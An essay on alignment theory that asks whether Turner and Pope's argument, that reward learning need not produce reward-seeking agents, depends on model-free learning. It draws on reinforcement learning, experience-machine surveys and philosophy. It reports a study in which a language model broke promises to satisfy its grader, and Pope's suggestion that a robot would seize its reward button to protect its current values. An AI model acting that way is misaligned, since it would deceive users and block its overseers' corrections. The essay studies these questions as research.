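# Does the human case for care without reward-maximization depend on model-free learning?

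## Reward, planning and the terms of the question

Suppose someone offers a parent a device that would give the parent deep and lasting satisfaction, with no guilt afterwards, while the parent's small child goes untended. The parent understands the offer, believes it and refuses. People seem to learn much of what they do through reward. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies this kind of learning in animals and machines, starts from the observation that a learner does more of what has brought reward in the past. If the parent came to look after the child because doing so was rewarding, it is at least puzzling that the parent turns down reward that comes without the work.

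Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems the aims that people intend for them, take refusals like this one as evidence that an agent shaped by reward need not aim at reward. Whether they are right may matter a good deal, because developers train AI systems with reward too. But some learners only repeat whatever worked before, while others build a picture of the world, look ahead, and may eventually work out where their reward comes from. It is not obvious which kind of learner a parent is, or whether a lesson drawn from a parent applies to a machine that plans. Stating the question precisely requires some vocabulary, because everyday words like "reward" and "goal" blur distinctions that matter to the argument.

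### What reward does to a learner

The reward signal is the number, or its counterpart in the brain, that a learning system receives and that drives changes in its behaviour. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, stress that it is not an object or event in the world. When a crying baby settles and smiles, the parent's reward signal is whatever then happens inside the parent's head that makes the same response more likely next time, not the smile itself. A memory or a hallucination could also trigger that signal. Sutton and Barto also doubt that a brain contains one master reward signal, and treat the single number as a summary of many neural signals from many systems, so the phrase "the parent's reward" is a simplification.

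The reward signal is also not simply pleasure. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes about brain-like AI, suspects in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the relation between the two is complicated. The device in the opening case was supposed to provide satisfaction, but the case is relevant to reward learning only if the device also drives the reward signal. We assume for now that it does.

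The reward function is the rule or circuit that produces the signal from what happens. In a machine, it may be a few lines of code that read a game's score. In the parent, it would be inherited circuitry that responds to, say, a smile or the weight of a sleeping child. The parent cannot inspect this circuitry. Byrnes includes a similar restriction in his definition of the agents he has in mind, which is that they cannot query their reward function about hypothetical cases, and they learn about it only by seeing what it does.

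A policy is a way of behaving, a mapping from situations to actions: if the child cries at night, get up. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, an action or a plan. Reward and value can differ sharply. Getting out of a warm bed brings the parent no reward at that moment, yet it may have a high value, because a quiet child usually follows. The simplest rule for learning such estimates is the temporal-difference update:

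V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the learner's current estimate for the situation it is in, V′ is its estimate for the next situation, and r is the reward signal that arrives in between. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The step size α, usually small, sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. The arrow means "replace the old V with this". The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what the learner now has reason to expect and what it expected a moment ago.

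Suppose V is 2 for lifting a screaming baby and V′ is 5 for the calm that follows, the lifting itself brings no reward, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and V rises to 2.25. The estimate rises before any reward arrives because the situation led to one that the parent already rates highly. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. Something similar seems to happen in brains. Sutton and Barto describe recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys, which at first fired when the monkey received a drop of apple juice. After training, many of them fired at the light that signalled the juice and no longer at the juice itself. When the expected juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual level.

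In the formula, r only updates an estimate. Whether the learner comes to want r is a separate question, and the parent's refusal is supposed to support the argument that the learner need not.

Much of this depends on credit assignment, the process that decides which thoughts, actions or features are strengthened or weakened after a reward. The parent gets up, warms a bottle, hums, thinks "she must be hungry", worries about tomorrow's meeting, and the baby settles. Any of these actions or thoughts might become more likely on the next bad night, and so might the thought "it will feel wonderful when she stops", if the parent had it. Byrnes imagines a crude rule in which a reward higher than predicted raises the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Under that rule, a parent who is thinking mostly about the baby will mostly come to value things about the baby.

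### Habit and foresight

Model-based learning means learning how the world works and choosing actions by predicting their consequences, while model-free learning means learning from past reward which actions or situations are good, without predicting consequences. For example, suppose a hungry office worker is told that the canteen has moved to the building across the yard. A worker who plans will walk across the yard. A worker who acts purely from habit will go to the old room, find it empty, and may have to do so several times before the habit changes, because news about the world doesn't affect a model-free learner's choices until the learner has acted on the old habit and been disappointed.

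Sutton and Barto illustrate the same contrast with a rat in a maze. Two turns lead to one of four boxes, with rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3, and the rat has learned the route to the 4. The experimenter then puts the rat straight into that box, where it finds a reward of only 1. A model-based rat updates its record of what the box contains, compares the routes again in its head, and heads for the 3 on its next run. A model-free rat has stored only how good each turn has been. It has no link between the box and the turns that lead there, so it must run the old route, perhaps many times, before its estimates fall.

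The model in this example has two parts. One predicts where each action leads, and the other predicts how much reward the agent will get there. The second part already gives the agent beliefs about reward, but the agent can believe that a certain box is worth 3 without understanding the circuitry that gives it that value.

These labels apply to ways of learning and choosing, and one animal can use both. Rats that have pressed a lever for food a moderate number of times soon press less once the food is made repellent to them, but after much longer training they keep pressing. In machines, "model-free" describes the training procedure, and Byrnes points out that a network trained this way might or might not learn to plan, depending on its architecture.

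### Actors, critics and models

Discussions of human learning often use the term "actor-critic", which is easily mistaken for a synonym of "model-free". An actor-critic design has an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which holds the value function and learns to evaluate those actions. The critic passes its temporal-difference error to the actor. A positive error makes the last action more likely in future, and a negative error makes it less likely. In the neural version that Sutton and Barto present, the actor has no direct access to the reward signal and learns only from the critic's error.

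None of this determines whether the system has a model of the world. The parent's critic might learn that lifting the baby is good purely from hundreds of actual nights, or partly from imagined ones. All four combinations of the two distinctions exist.

| | Without a model of the world | With a model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor and critic** | A basic actor-critic learner: it acts, and the critic's error after each real step adjusts the actor | DreamerV2: an actor and a critic practise on imagined sequences of events |
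| **No separate actor and critic** | Q-learning: the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and takes the highest | The maze rat with a map: it compares the predicted reward of each route and takes the best |

People tend to forget systems that combine a learned model with reward maximization, such as DreamerV2, a program that plays Atari video games. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains that DreamerV2 first learns a model of the game from experience, then trains its actor and critic purely inside that model, with 2,500 imagined sequences running in parallel on one graphics processor. The model predicts the rewards in these sequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the aim of this training as an actor that picks actions leading to high imagined returns.

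Systems that use a model differ in when they look ahead. Dreamer simulates futures during training, and its actor can then respond to a real situation without a new search. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) compares it with MuZero, a game-playing program that combines a learned model with search to look ahead before it moves. Planners also differ in what they plan for, since they score predicted futures in different ways.

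Sutton and Barto think that actor-critic algorithms fit the anatomy of the mammalian brain particularly well. Even if they are right, that would not make the parent a model-free learner or show whether the refusal came from habit or foresight.

### A test for reward-targeting

In ordinary life, the reward signal and the outcomes that produce it arrive together, so an agent's behaviour seldom shows which one it is pursuing. A test can separate them by offering the agent a choice between the reward signal without the outcome that used to produce it and the outcome without the reward signal. An agent is reward-targeting if it understands both options and reliably chooses the reward signal.

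The opening case comes close to this, but a parent who refuses the device still keeps the usual satisfactions of raising a child. The strict version removes those too. Either the parent has the satisfaction and the child goes untended, or the child thrives and the parent never feels any reward from it. Neither option can be a means to anything else. If a parent accepted a week on the device to get the child medical treatment, the parent's goal would be the treatment.

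Whether people target reward may also be a matter of degree. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, caring only about reward. Many people would happily use the device if it meant missing only an afternoon's television, but not if the child were at stake. Whether they count as reward-targeting therefore depends on what they would have to give up.

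Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on two sets of invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty; in the second, the preferences are swapped. They then gave the model a task it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. Their measure, which they call reward-seeking, is broader than reward-targeting as defined here. It includes a model that seeks the grader's approval in order to protect some other aim, which the strict test would count as pursuing reward only as a means.

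Three other things look like reward-targeting. One is getting a lot of reward. A devoted parent may get a lot of it over twenty years and still refuse the device. Højmark and colleagues likewise note that a model can score highly without representing reward.

Another is exploiting a flawed reward function. A parent's reward circuitry might respond to quiet, whether or not the child is well, and the parent might learn to hand over a phone at the first whimper. This exploits the flaw, but the parent may want only quiet, and might well refuse a device that supplied the reward signal along with constant noise.

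Wireheading means producing the reward signal directly, by acting on its source, instead of by doing what it was meant to reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. According to AISafety.info's *what is wireheading*, some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. The parent's device is an offer of wireheading. Wireheading differs from reward-targeting in being an act rather than a disposition to choose. A rat may press only because pressing has been heavily reinforced, with no thought of reward. And a reward-targeting agent may never act on the source of its reward, if pleasing whoever hands it out is easier.

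Learned care is a disposition, acquired through reward, to promote another's welfare even when doing so brings less reward. On the strict test, someone with learned care would choose for the child to thrive even if they got no satisfaction from it. But refusing reward is not enough to show care. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Such an agent might pass up any amount of reward to keep running right, and it would not care about the coin.

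The parent could have a similar but less far-fetched problem if they were attached to the sight of a happy child rather than to the child. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, discusses a "delusion box", a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent can act to raise the reward it observes. A version for parents would test for this problem by offering to show them a flourishing child for the rest of their lives, whatever happened to the real one. A parent who understands this and still refuses has passed about as hard a test of caring as one could set. However, the refusal would look the same if the attachment had been there from birth and owed nothing to reward, so the claim that the care was learned needs separate evidence.

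## The argument from human care, premise by premise

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built an argument on cases like the parent's in a group of 2022 essays. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. One of the essays, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, is mostly about method. People are the only general intelligences known to have developed values that humans can live with, so Turner and Pope suggest studying how such values form by starting with how people got theirs. Pope has tentatively guessed that human learning supplies about 60% of the evidence on how a learner's goals relate to its training signal, and that current machine learning supplies only a small part of the rest.

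They do not set out their argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. People acquire most of their values during their lives, by learning from reward.
2. Those values include care for things in the world, such as a child or a friend, and not only for their own experiences.
3. People can understand that they have reward circuitry and that something could act on it directly.
4. Most people who understand this still do not make reward their main aim.
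5. So learning from reward does not by itself produce reward-targeting.

If the premises are true, people are a counterexample to the claim that reward learning always produces agents that pursue reward. The argument does not show how often such exceptions occur or what causes them. The forum essay *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* accepts Turner's view only in a similarly narrow form, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximize its reward function.

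The first premise needs the most defence. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope said that the genome specifies simple reward circuits and the general layout of the brain, and that most of the rest is learned. Filan objected that twins raised apart have many similar preferences, and perhaps even go to church about equally often. Pope replied that he expects most traits to be about half genetic, but thinks that genes mainly work by adjusting what a person finds rewarding. For example, a person whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably learn to like sweets.

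Pope also described an experiment that fits the premise less well. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although every spray had been unpleasant. Pope explains this by proposing that an inherited rule can attach value to something the animal has learned about, in this case the place where salt comes from. If care for children works partly like this, reward did not teach all of it, and the parent's refusal is weaker evidence about what reward teaches.

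The second premise is that people care about more than what they see and feel. In *General alignment properties*, Turner contrasts people with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans to maximize reward. AIXI values only its observations, whereas people generally care about dogs, which exist whether or not anyone is looking at them.

The third premise is needed because someone who does not know that reward has a source cannot turn down an offer to tamper with it. This premise is probably the easiest to grant, since most adults know roughly what an addictive drug does.

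The fourth premise is limited to people's "main aim" because people may also want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This is close to the strict test for reward-targeting. He admits that people would choose reward in some versions of this test. For example, he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gives no pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He claims that people have weaker, secondary desires for reward alongside stronger desires for other things. We would need evidence about people's choices to know how often they put those other things first.

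### From a pouch of juice to a plan

The premises don't explain how a reward signal could produce care. Pope and Turner's essay *The shard theory of human values* proposes an explanation, and its main example is a baby who likes juice.

At first the pouch is within reach. The baby grabs it and drinks, and an inherited circuit produces a reward signal in response to the sugar. Credit assignment then strengthens the baby's tendency to grab when a pouch is in front of it. This tendency is little more than a reflex and doesn't require the baby to predict anything.

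Later the pouch is somewhere else in the room. Moving around sometimes brings it into view, and the baby then grabs it out of habit, so credit assignment strengthens moving around too. The baby's brain is also constantly learning to predict what it will see and feel next, whether or not any reward arrives. The baby gradually learns the layout of the house, including where the juice is usually kept. The baby can then find juice by working out where a pouch might be, and credit assignment strengthens that kind of thinking as well.

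By this stage the child can imagine several courses of action and prefer the one that ends in juice. Pope and Turner attribute that preference to a "shard", their term for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. They describe shards as bidding for and against plans. The juice shard bids for plans that the child's own world model predicts will lead to drinking juice.

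The early steps are fairly safe because they resemble ordinary conditioning. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and finds that resemblance, but argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than the theory suggests. For example, a parent who decides to be more patient may change what they value without any particular moment of reward causing the change.

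The last step is conjecture, and much of the argument depends on it. In the story, the child scores imagined plans by whether they contain juice, but it could instead score them by how much reward they are likely to bring. The child would go to the fridge either way, so watching it at home would not show which method it uses. The story's assumption may be right, but the fact that sugar reward trained the child does not establish it.

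The account of caring about people has the same structure. CHAI's notice of *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it with an example about friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, their reward circuitry activates, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. To explain care for children, Pope and Turner suggest that people may inherit a circuit that responds crudely to smiles. An adult who comforts a frightened child or keeps the child out of danger is likely to get a smile. Over many occasions, the adult may come to value the child's happiness and safety.

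This requires several guesses. The first is that the smile circuit exists, which they offer only as a possibility. The second is that credit assignment picks out the child's welfare rather than the smile, which is what the adult sees at the moment of reward. If it picked out the smile, the adult might accept the delusion box, with its lifelong view of a flourishing child. The third is that the resulting care still guides the adult's plans when the child is out of sight. According to the theory, particular contexts activate a shard, and the adult learned this one mostly with the child in the room. Parents do worry about children who are far away, so the learning would have to generalize well beyond the situations that produced it.

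### What credit assignment strengthens

Even if care begins this way, we still need to explain why reward itself doesn't become the goal. Turner's essay contains three explanations that are easy to confuse but make different assumptions about the agent: (a) credit assignment strengthens thoughts about other things, (b) the agent has never tried getting reward directly, and (c) the agent foresees what would happen if it did.

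In his example of credit assignment, you go out for pizza with friends after work, take a bite, and the taste triggers a reward signal. Before that, you may have been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza place was nearby, or that it was time to take out your wallet. Credit assignment makes these thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so you become someone who likes pizza and evenings with friends.

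Turner accepts that if you had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would strengthen that thought and make you slightly more interested in reward for its own sake. After enough such meals, you might end up wireheading. But he thinks you would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, and credit assignment would also strengthen those thoughts.

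Turner imagines a robot that receives reward for putting away trash in a blue room. Nobody expects it to begin by thinking about how to keep the walls blue, and he sees no more reason to expect it to begin by thinking about reward. His argument seems right for a beginner with no concept of reward, but it is less convincing for a learner with many different tasks, because the walls change from room to room and the reward is always there. Turner notes in his essay that if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, every task may strengthen thinking about reward, while only the mazes strengthen thinking about mazes. He adds that training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In 2025 he also acknowledged that a language model may already have thoughts about reward before reward training begins.

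It also matters what credit assignment actually changes. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. One simple training method, REINFORCE, shows the difference. After each action it adjusts the network by the rule

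θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. G is the total reward that followed, and α is the step size. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to shift θ to make the action more probable. If the network lifts a crying baby and the reward that follows is positive, lifting becomes more likely. A larger G makes a larger change, and a G of zero makes none.

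Reward therefore enters the rule only as a multiplier. The rule doesn't require the network to represent G, let alone want it, and this is the strongest part of Turner's case. But the rule also has no terms for thoughts about babies or pizza. It changes whatever network parameters affect the probability of the action, and saying that this strengthens care for the baby is an interpretation. Turner says he is not certain that his plain-English descriptions of such updates are legitimate.

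This explanation doesn't seem to need model-free learning. Byrnes's crude rule, under which a better-than-expected reward raises the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about, could operate in someone with a detailed model of the world. A parent who gets such a reward while picturing the child safe at school next year could come to value that future. The explanation does need the agent's choices to depend on what credit assignment has strengthened. If an agent already ranks its plans by predicted reward, a good pizza only teaches it that pizza is a source of reward, without changing its standard for choosing.

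### What the agent has never tried

Turner illustrates the second explanation with a drug on the other side of the world. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will eventually learn the best possible policy for its reward function. If those conditions always held, he says, your learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict.

He illustrates this with value iteration, which estimates the value of every situation by repeatedly passing value backwards from each situation to those that lead to it. Suppose taking the drug is worth 100, you are ten steps away, and each step multiplies value by a discount of 0.9. The drug then adds 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, to the value of setting off. If everything you could do at home adds up to 20, the best policy is to start travelling.

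Real people don't do this, and Turner's explanation is that the theorems' conditions fail. The theorems require a learner to try every action at least once, and any real agent that did so would soon be dead. So a real agent will probably never try the drug, or the device that produces reward directly. In the REINFORCE rule, an action the agent never takes never appears as *a*, so the reward it would have brought can't strengthen it.

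This protection can end with the first dose. Turner considers an AI that presses its reward button by accident early in training, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model what pressing it would do. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

It also depends on the agent not acting on predictions about things it hasn't tried. In Turner's own example, value iteration can recommend the journey to someone who has never taken the drug, because it is a planning method that starts from a complete model of the environment, including where the rewards are. Only methods that learn values from experience alone, such as Q-learning, need to try everything. A planner with an incomplete model falls in between. It may predict from what it knows that the device would be extremely rewarding, without ever having tried it.

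Of the three explanations, only this one depends on model-free learning. It also fits the opening case poorly. The parent has never used the device, but understands the offer and believes it. If the parent chose by predicted reward, that belief would be enough to make the device attractive. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain the parent's informed refusal, though it may help explain how someone reaches adulthood without becoming a wireheader.

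### What the agent foresees

The third explanation starts with an agent that already cares about something. Turner's trash robot has learned to plan for a clean room, and it discovers a button that produces its reward signal. It predicts that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press, that after enough presses it would want little else, and that the room would then fill with trash. Since it ranks futures by how clean the room is, it leaves the button alone. On Turner's best model, this is also why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can see that wireheading would lead them to stop looking after their dogs.

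An answer in the forum discussion *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* gives a slightly different version. A learner that discovers a far better source of reward would have no reason to keep its old values. The values people still have are therefore mostly ones with something like an instinct for self-preservation, which makes people apprehensive about wireheading. In this version, the apprehension need not involve explicit reasoning about the future. But a person must still recognize that an unfamiliar device threatens what they value, and that takes some prediction.

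In a remark that Turner quotes, Pope adds that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, because the robot would be protecting its existing aims, though someone watching it seize the button might conclude that it wanted reward.

This explanation does not work for an agent that can't predict consequences. A purely habitual robot could fail to press the button, but it couldn't refuse to press it because of what would happen to the room. That doesn't quite mean a model-based method must have trained the agent. A commenter in the thread under *Non myopia stories* cites a network trained on the board game Othello that counts as model-free but turned out to contain a model of the board. The explanation depends on whether the agent can look ahead when it makes the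 choice.

The juice story already includes this ability, since by the end the child uses a model of the house to choose among imagined futures. Pope is also explicit that he thinks people have such models. In his conversation with Filan, he says that most of a person's cognition comes from learning to predict, with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it, and that values partly consist in preferring one plan to another. So the argument describes learners who plan and whose preferences among plans come from past reward, rather than people who act only from habit.

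But foresight doesn't explain where those preferences came from. The robot refuses because it already cares about the room. A planner that ranked futures by predicted reward could foresee the same consequences and press the button because of them. For Turner's argument to work, credit assignment must produce care before foresight can protect it, and perhaps inexperience must keep the learner away from the button in the meantime. The order matters for people too, since a teenager who becomes addicted early may never have developed much care that foresight could protect.

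### The scope of Turner's essay

On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Reward is not the optimization target* to explain that the piece addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. The note also names PPO, a related method. In a comment that Seth Herd quotes in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner says he "should have stated up-front" that this was the scope.

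Some readers took this as a retreat. In the thread under *Non myopia stories*, one commenter cites Turner's admission that certain planning algorithms "do optimize the reward" and concludes that his thesis doesn't apply to model-based agents. The commenter adds that agents that can plan should outperform purely backward-looking ones, which must suffer predictable losses before they change. If that is right, a result about model-free learners may have little bearing on the most capable systems. Herd likewise expects the systems that matter most for safety to pursue reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

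Turner replies in the thread that the critic has misread him. He says that only the essay's analysis was limited to the model-free case, and he thinks its lesson extends further. The admission concerned two particular algorithms, and he distinguishes planners that search explicitly for reward from those that use search in other ways. In a footnote to the version of the essay on his own website, he writes that he expects he would reach similar conclusions about model-based algorithms, with AIXI a likely exception. He suggests there that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search at the moment of choice.

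None of this was entirely new in 2023. In the original essay, Turner had already considered whether the choice of algorithm matters, and his answer was that it might. He had begun with model-free methods and considered a few model-based ones. He thought the main lessons would carry over, but that the set-up would substantially affect which values an agent developed.

The REINFORCE rule shows that a network can learn from reward without representing it. The essay does not show the same for a planner, which may well contain an explicit prediction of reward. In the note, Turner concedes that an agent whose choices come mainly from searching for the highest reward is optimizing reward. He expects many other planners to be different, but this is a considered opinion that the essay's analysis does not establish.

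But the note does not concede that every agent with a model pursues reward, and it does not affect the four premises about people, since none of them mentions policy gradients. If people learn their values from reward, plan ahead, understand the device and still refuse it, they are a counterexample whatever algorithm their brains use. However, Turner can no longer explain the parent's refusal just by pointing to the mathematics of policy gradients. He would have to show either that people acquire their values in a similar enough way, even though they plan with a model, or that something else keeps their planning directed at the child.

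## Do people put those they love ahead of reward?

Turner's argument depends on people refusing reward because they care about others. A parent who turns down the device might do so for the child's sake, or might have underestimated how rewarding the device would be. Seth Herd, whose research in cognitive neuroscience dealt largely with dopamine, favours the second explanation and thinks people do optimize for reward, but badly.

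Herd accepts the facts Turner relies on. People sacrifice their lives for others, and they usually say they would refuse a machine offering a simulated life full of rewarding experiences. But he thinks people decide about such a machine by picturing a few striking outcomes, noticing how good or bad each one seems, and taking a rough average. The suffering of the family they would leave behind is very striking, so it counts for a lot. He thinks nobody adds up the reward that decades inside the machine would bring.

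Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent pictures four happy scenes in the machine, worth +5 each, and one scene of the child crying at the door, worth −30. The average is −2, so the parent refuses. But a parent inside the machine would never see the child at the door, so an accurate forecast of the parent's own reward would count that scene as 0. The average would then be +4, and the parent should accept. If Herd is right, the parent refuses because they forecast their own reward incorrectly.

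Herd infers that more rational and capable people should pursue reward more strictly, and he expects the more sophisticated hedonists to get into the machine. Someone replied that any such tendency must be weak, because some very rational and capable people choose against reward when it conflicts directly with what they care about most. They added that even a real correlation would prove little, just as cleverer people preferring classical music to K-pop would not make classical music the hidden aim of everyone's taste.

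I think the reply is right about the correlation, but neither side has data, and Herd says he isn't sure how anyone would test the question. Clever people may also be as easily swayed by a vivid image as anyone else. Better evidence against Herd would be people who understand the mistake he describes and still refuse.

### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer you a lifetime of whatever experiences you like. You won't remember plugging in, so everything will seem real. Everyone else can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He was arguing against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it,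 but a refusal also seems to count against psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure.

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told some that real life would be a maximum-security prison and others that it would be the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's story to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and gave others a new story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences, and he must now choose one permanently. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would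 be equally happy.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), a set of conference slides, reports two online surveys. The first offered people a machine of their own. The second added that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would have no further contact with them. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* report how professional philosophers answered the plain question of whether they would enter.

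| Survey | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine? | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard, as Rowland reports | Leave the machine for prison? | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard, as Rowland reports | Leave the machine for Monaco? | about 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2019) | Enter your own machine? | 140 | 58% |
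| Weijers (2019) | The same, with family and friends gone | 101 | 32% |
| PhilPeople | Philosophers: would you enter? | 1,642 | 77% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. Half of his students would have stayed in the machine even when real life meant wealth in Monaco, which is odd if people greatly value reality. The bias is well established. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes two experiments, with 311 and 316 participants, that found strong support for it in three of four classic decision problems. But De Brigard's groups were very small, and the students told they were prisoners in real life would have given up pleasure as well as a familiar life by leaving the machine.

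Weijers's figures give a better idea of how much status quo bias matters. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower in the story of Boris than in Nozick's story. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting Boris's past so that neither life was the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably weakens status quo bias too, so the bias may account for 12 to 24 of the 84 points in Nozick's story. That is a substantial share, but it leaves most of the refusals unexplained.

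Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. Basil Smith argues that people want to keep particular things they value, such as their friends and their home. The 2019 surveys fit this, since refusals fell from 58% to 32% when family and friends were out of reach. The drop is awkward for Nozick, because reality seems to matter less than the people in it. It fits better with Turner's view that people learn to care about their friends. However, someone who wanted only their friends' company would also find reality less attractive without them.

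Rowland's 90% looks like the strongest result in the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. I think a more serious problem is that when both lives are equally happy, even a tiny preference for reality is enough to make someone choose it. The result shows that many people want something besides pleasure, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

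Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested an offer closer to the parent's device. In their version of Nozick's story, 29% accepted the machine. They then replaced it with a pill that improves how people feel without changing what they perceive, so people who take it don't have to leave anyone behind. Acceptance rose to 53%. Turner can accept this result, since he allows that people also want reward.

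Unfortunately for Turner's argument, these surveys mostly exclude care. In the Boris stories and the 2019 surveys, participants were told to ignore the effects on family and say what would be best for the person choosing. In Nozick's story, nobody needs the person choosing. Some participants took others into account anyway. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Researchers on well-being treat such answers as failures to follow the instructions. These answers are the most relevant ones here, but they are only a few remarks on survey forms.

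### Is care a means to one's own satisfaction?

A parent who would always refuse the machine might still care for the child only as a source of satisfaction. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic argument against this view in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Food pleases a hungry person because they want food. Likewise, a child's recovery delights a parent because the parent already wanted it. Someone who wanted only pleasure would have little to take pleasure in, so people must want other things too.

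In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out that Butler shows only that the desire for the child's recovery comes before the pleasure, not that the parent wants the recovery for its own sake. The parent might want it because they expect it to feel good, as a traveller wants a ticket for the sake of the journey, and they would still be delighted when the child recovered. Reward learning could produce such a desire by teaching the parent that a healthy child predicts reward.

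Sober and Wilson therefore argue from evolution. They compare two designs for a parent. One parent ultimately wants only to feel good, and helps the child because it is painful to believe that the child is in danger. This parent will fail to help if the belief doesn't hurt enough, or if there is an easier way to stop the pain. The other parent has the same feelings but also wants the child to be safe for its own sake, so if one motive fails, the other may still lead the parent to help. The second design also seems no harder to evolve, since both parents must be able to form beliefs about the child. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection probably produced parents of the second kind.

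The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that evolution could have made the purely self-interested parent just as reliable, by building in a link between the child's welfare and the parent's own that no reasoning could break. The evolutionary argument alone can't settle whether it did, because that depends on how the mind works.

Even if Sober and Wilson are right, their argument only partly helps Turner, because they attribute parental care to evolution rather than to reward during life. Care for an unrelated friend would be a clearer example of something learned.

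### The child or the belief

A hypothetical choice can separate the child's welfare from everything the parent will ever feel about it. In the first option, the child is safe and happy, but the parent will believe for the rest of their life that the child is suffering. In the second, which resembles the delusion box, the child suffers, but the parent will believe that the child is well. The parent will forget having chosen in either case.

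A parent who wanted only reward, and forecast it accurately, would take the second option because the first means years of grief, while a parent who cared about the child would take the first. The surveys cover similar questions but not this exact choice. The same is true of Shelly Kagan's story, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, about a businessman who is happy because he wrongly believes that his family loves him. Most people think his life would be better if the love were real, but that is a judgement about what is good for him, whereas the parent must accept years of grief for the child's good.

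I expect most parents would say they would take the first option. Sober and Wilson would not regard that as decisive. They point out that a hedonist can say people refuse Nozick's machine because thinking about plugging in is unpleasant. Similarly, a parent who imagines condemning the child feels terrible immediately, and choosing the child's safety stops the feeling. The parent's choice might therefore be selfish, made for a minute's relief even though the lifelong grief that follows is far worse.

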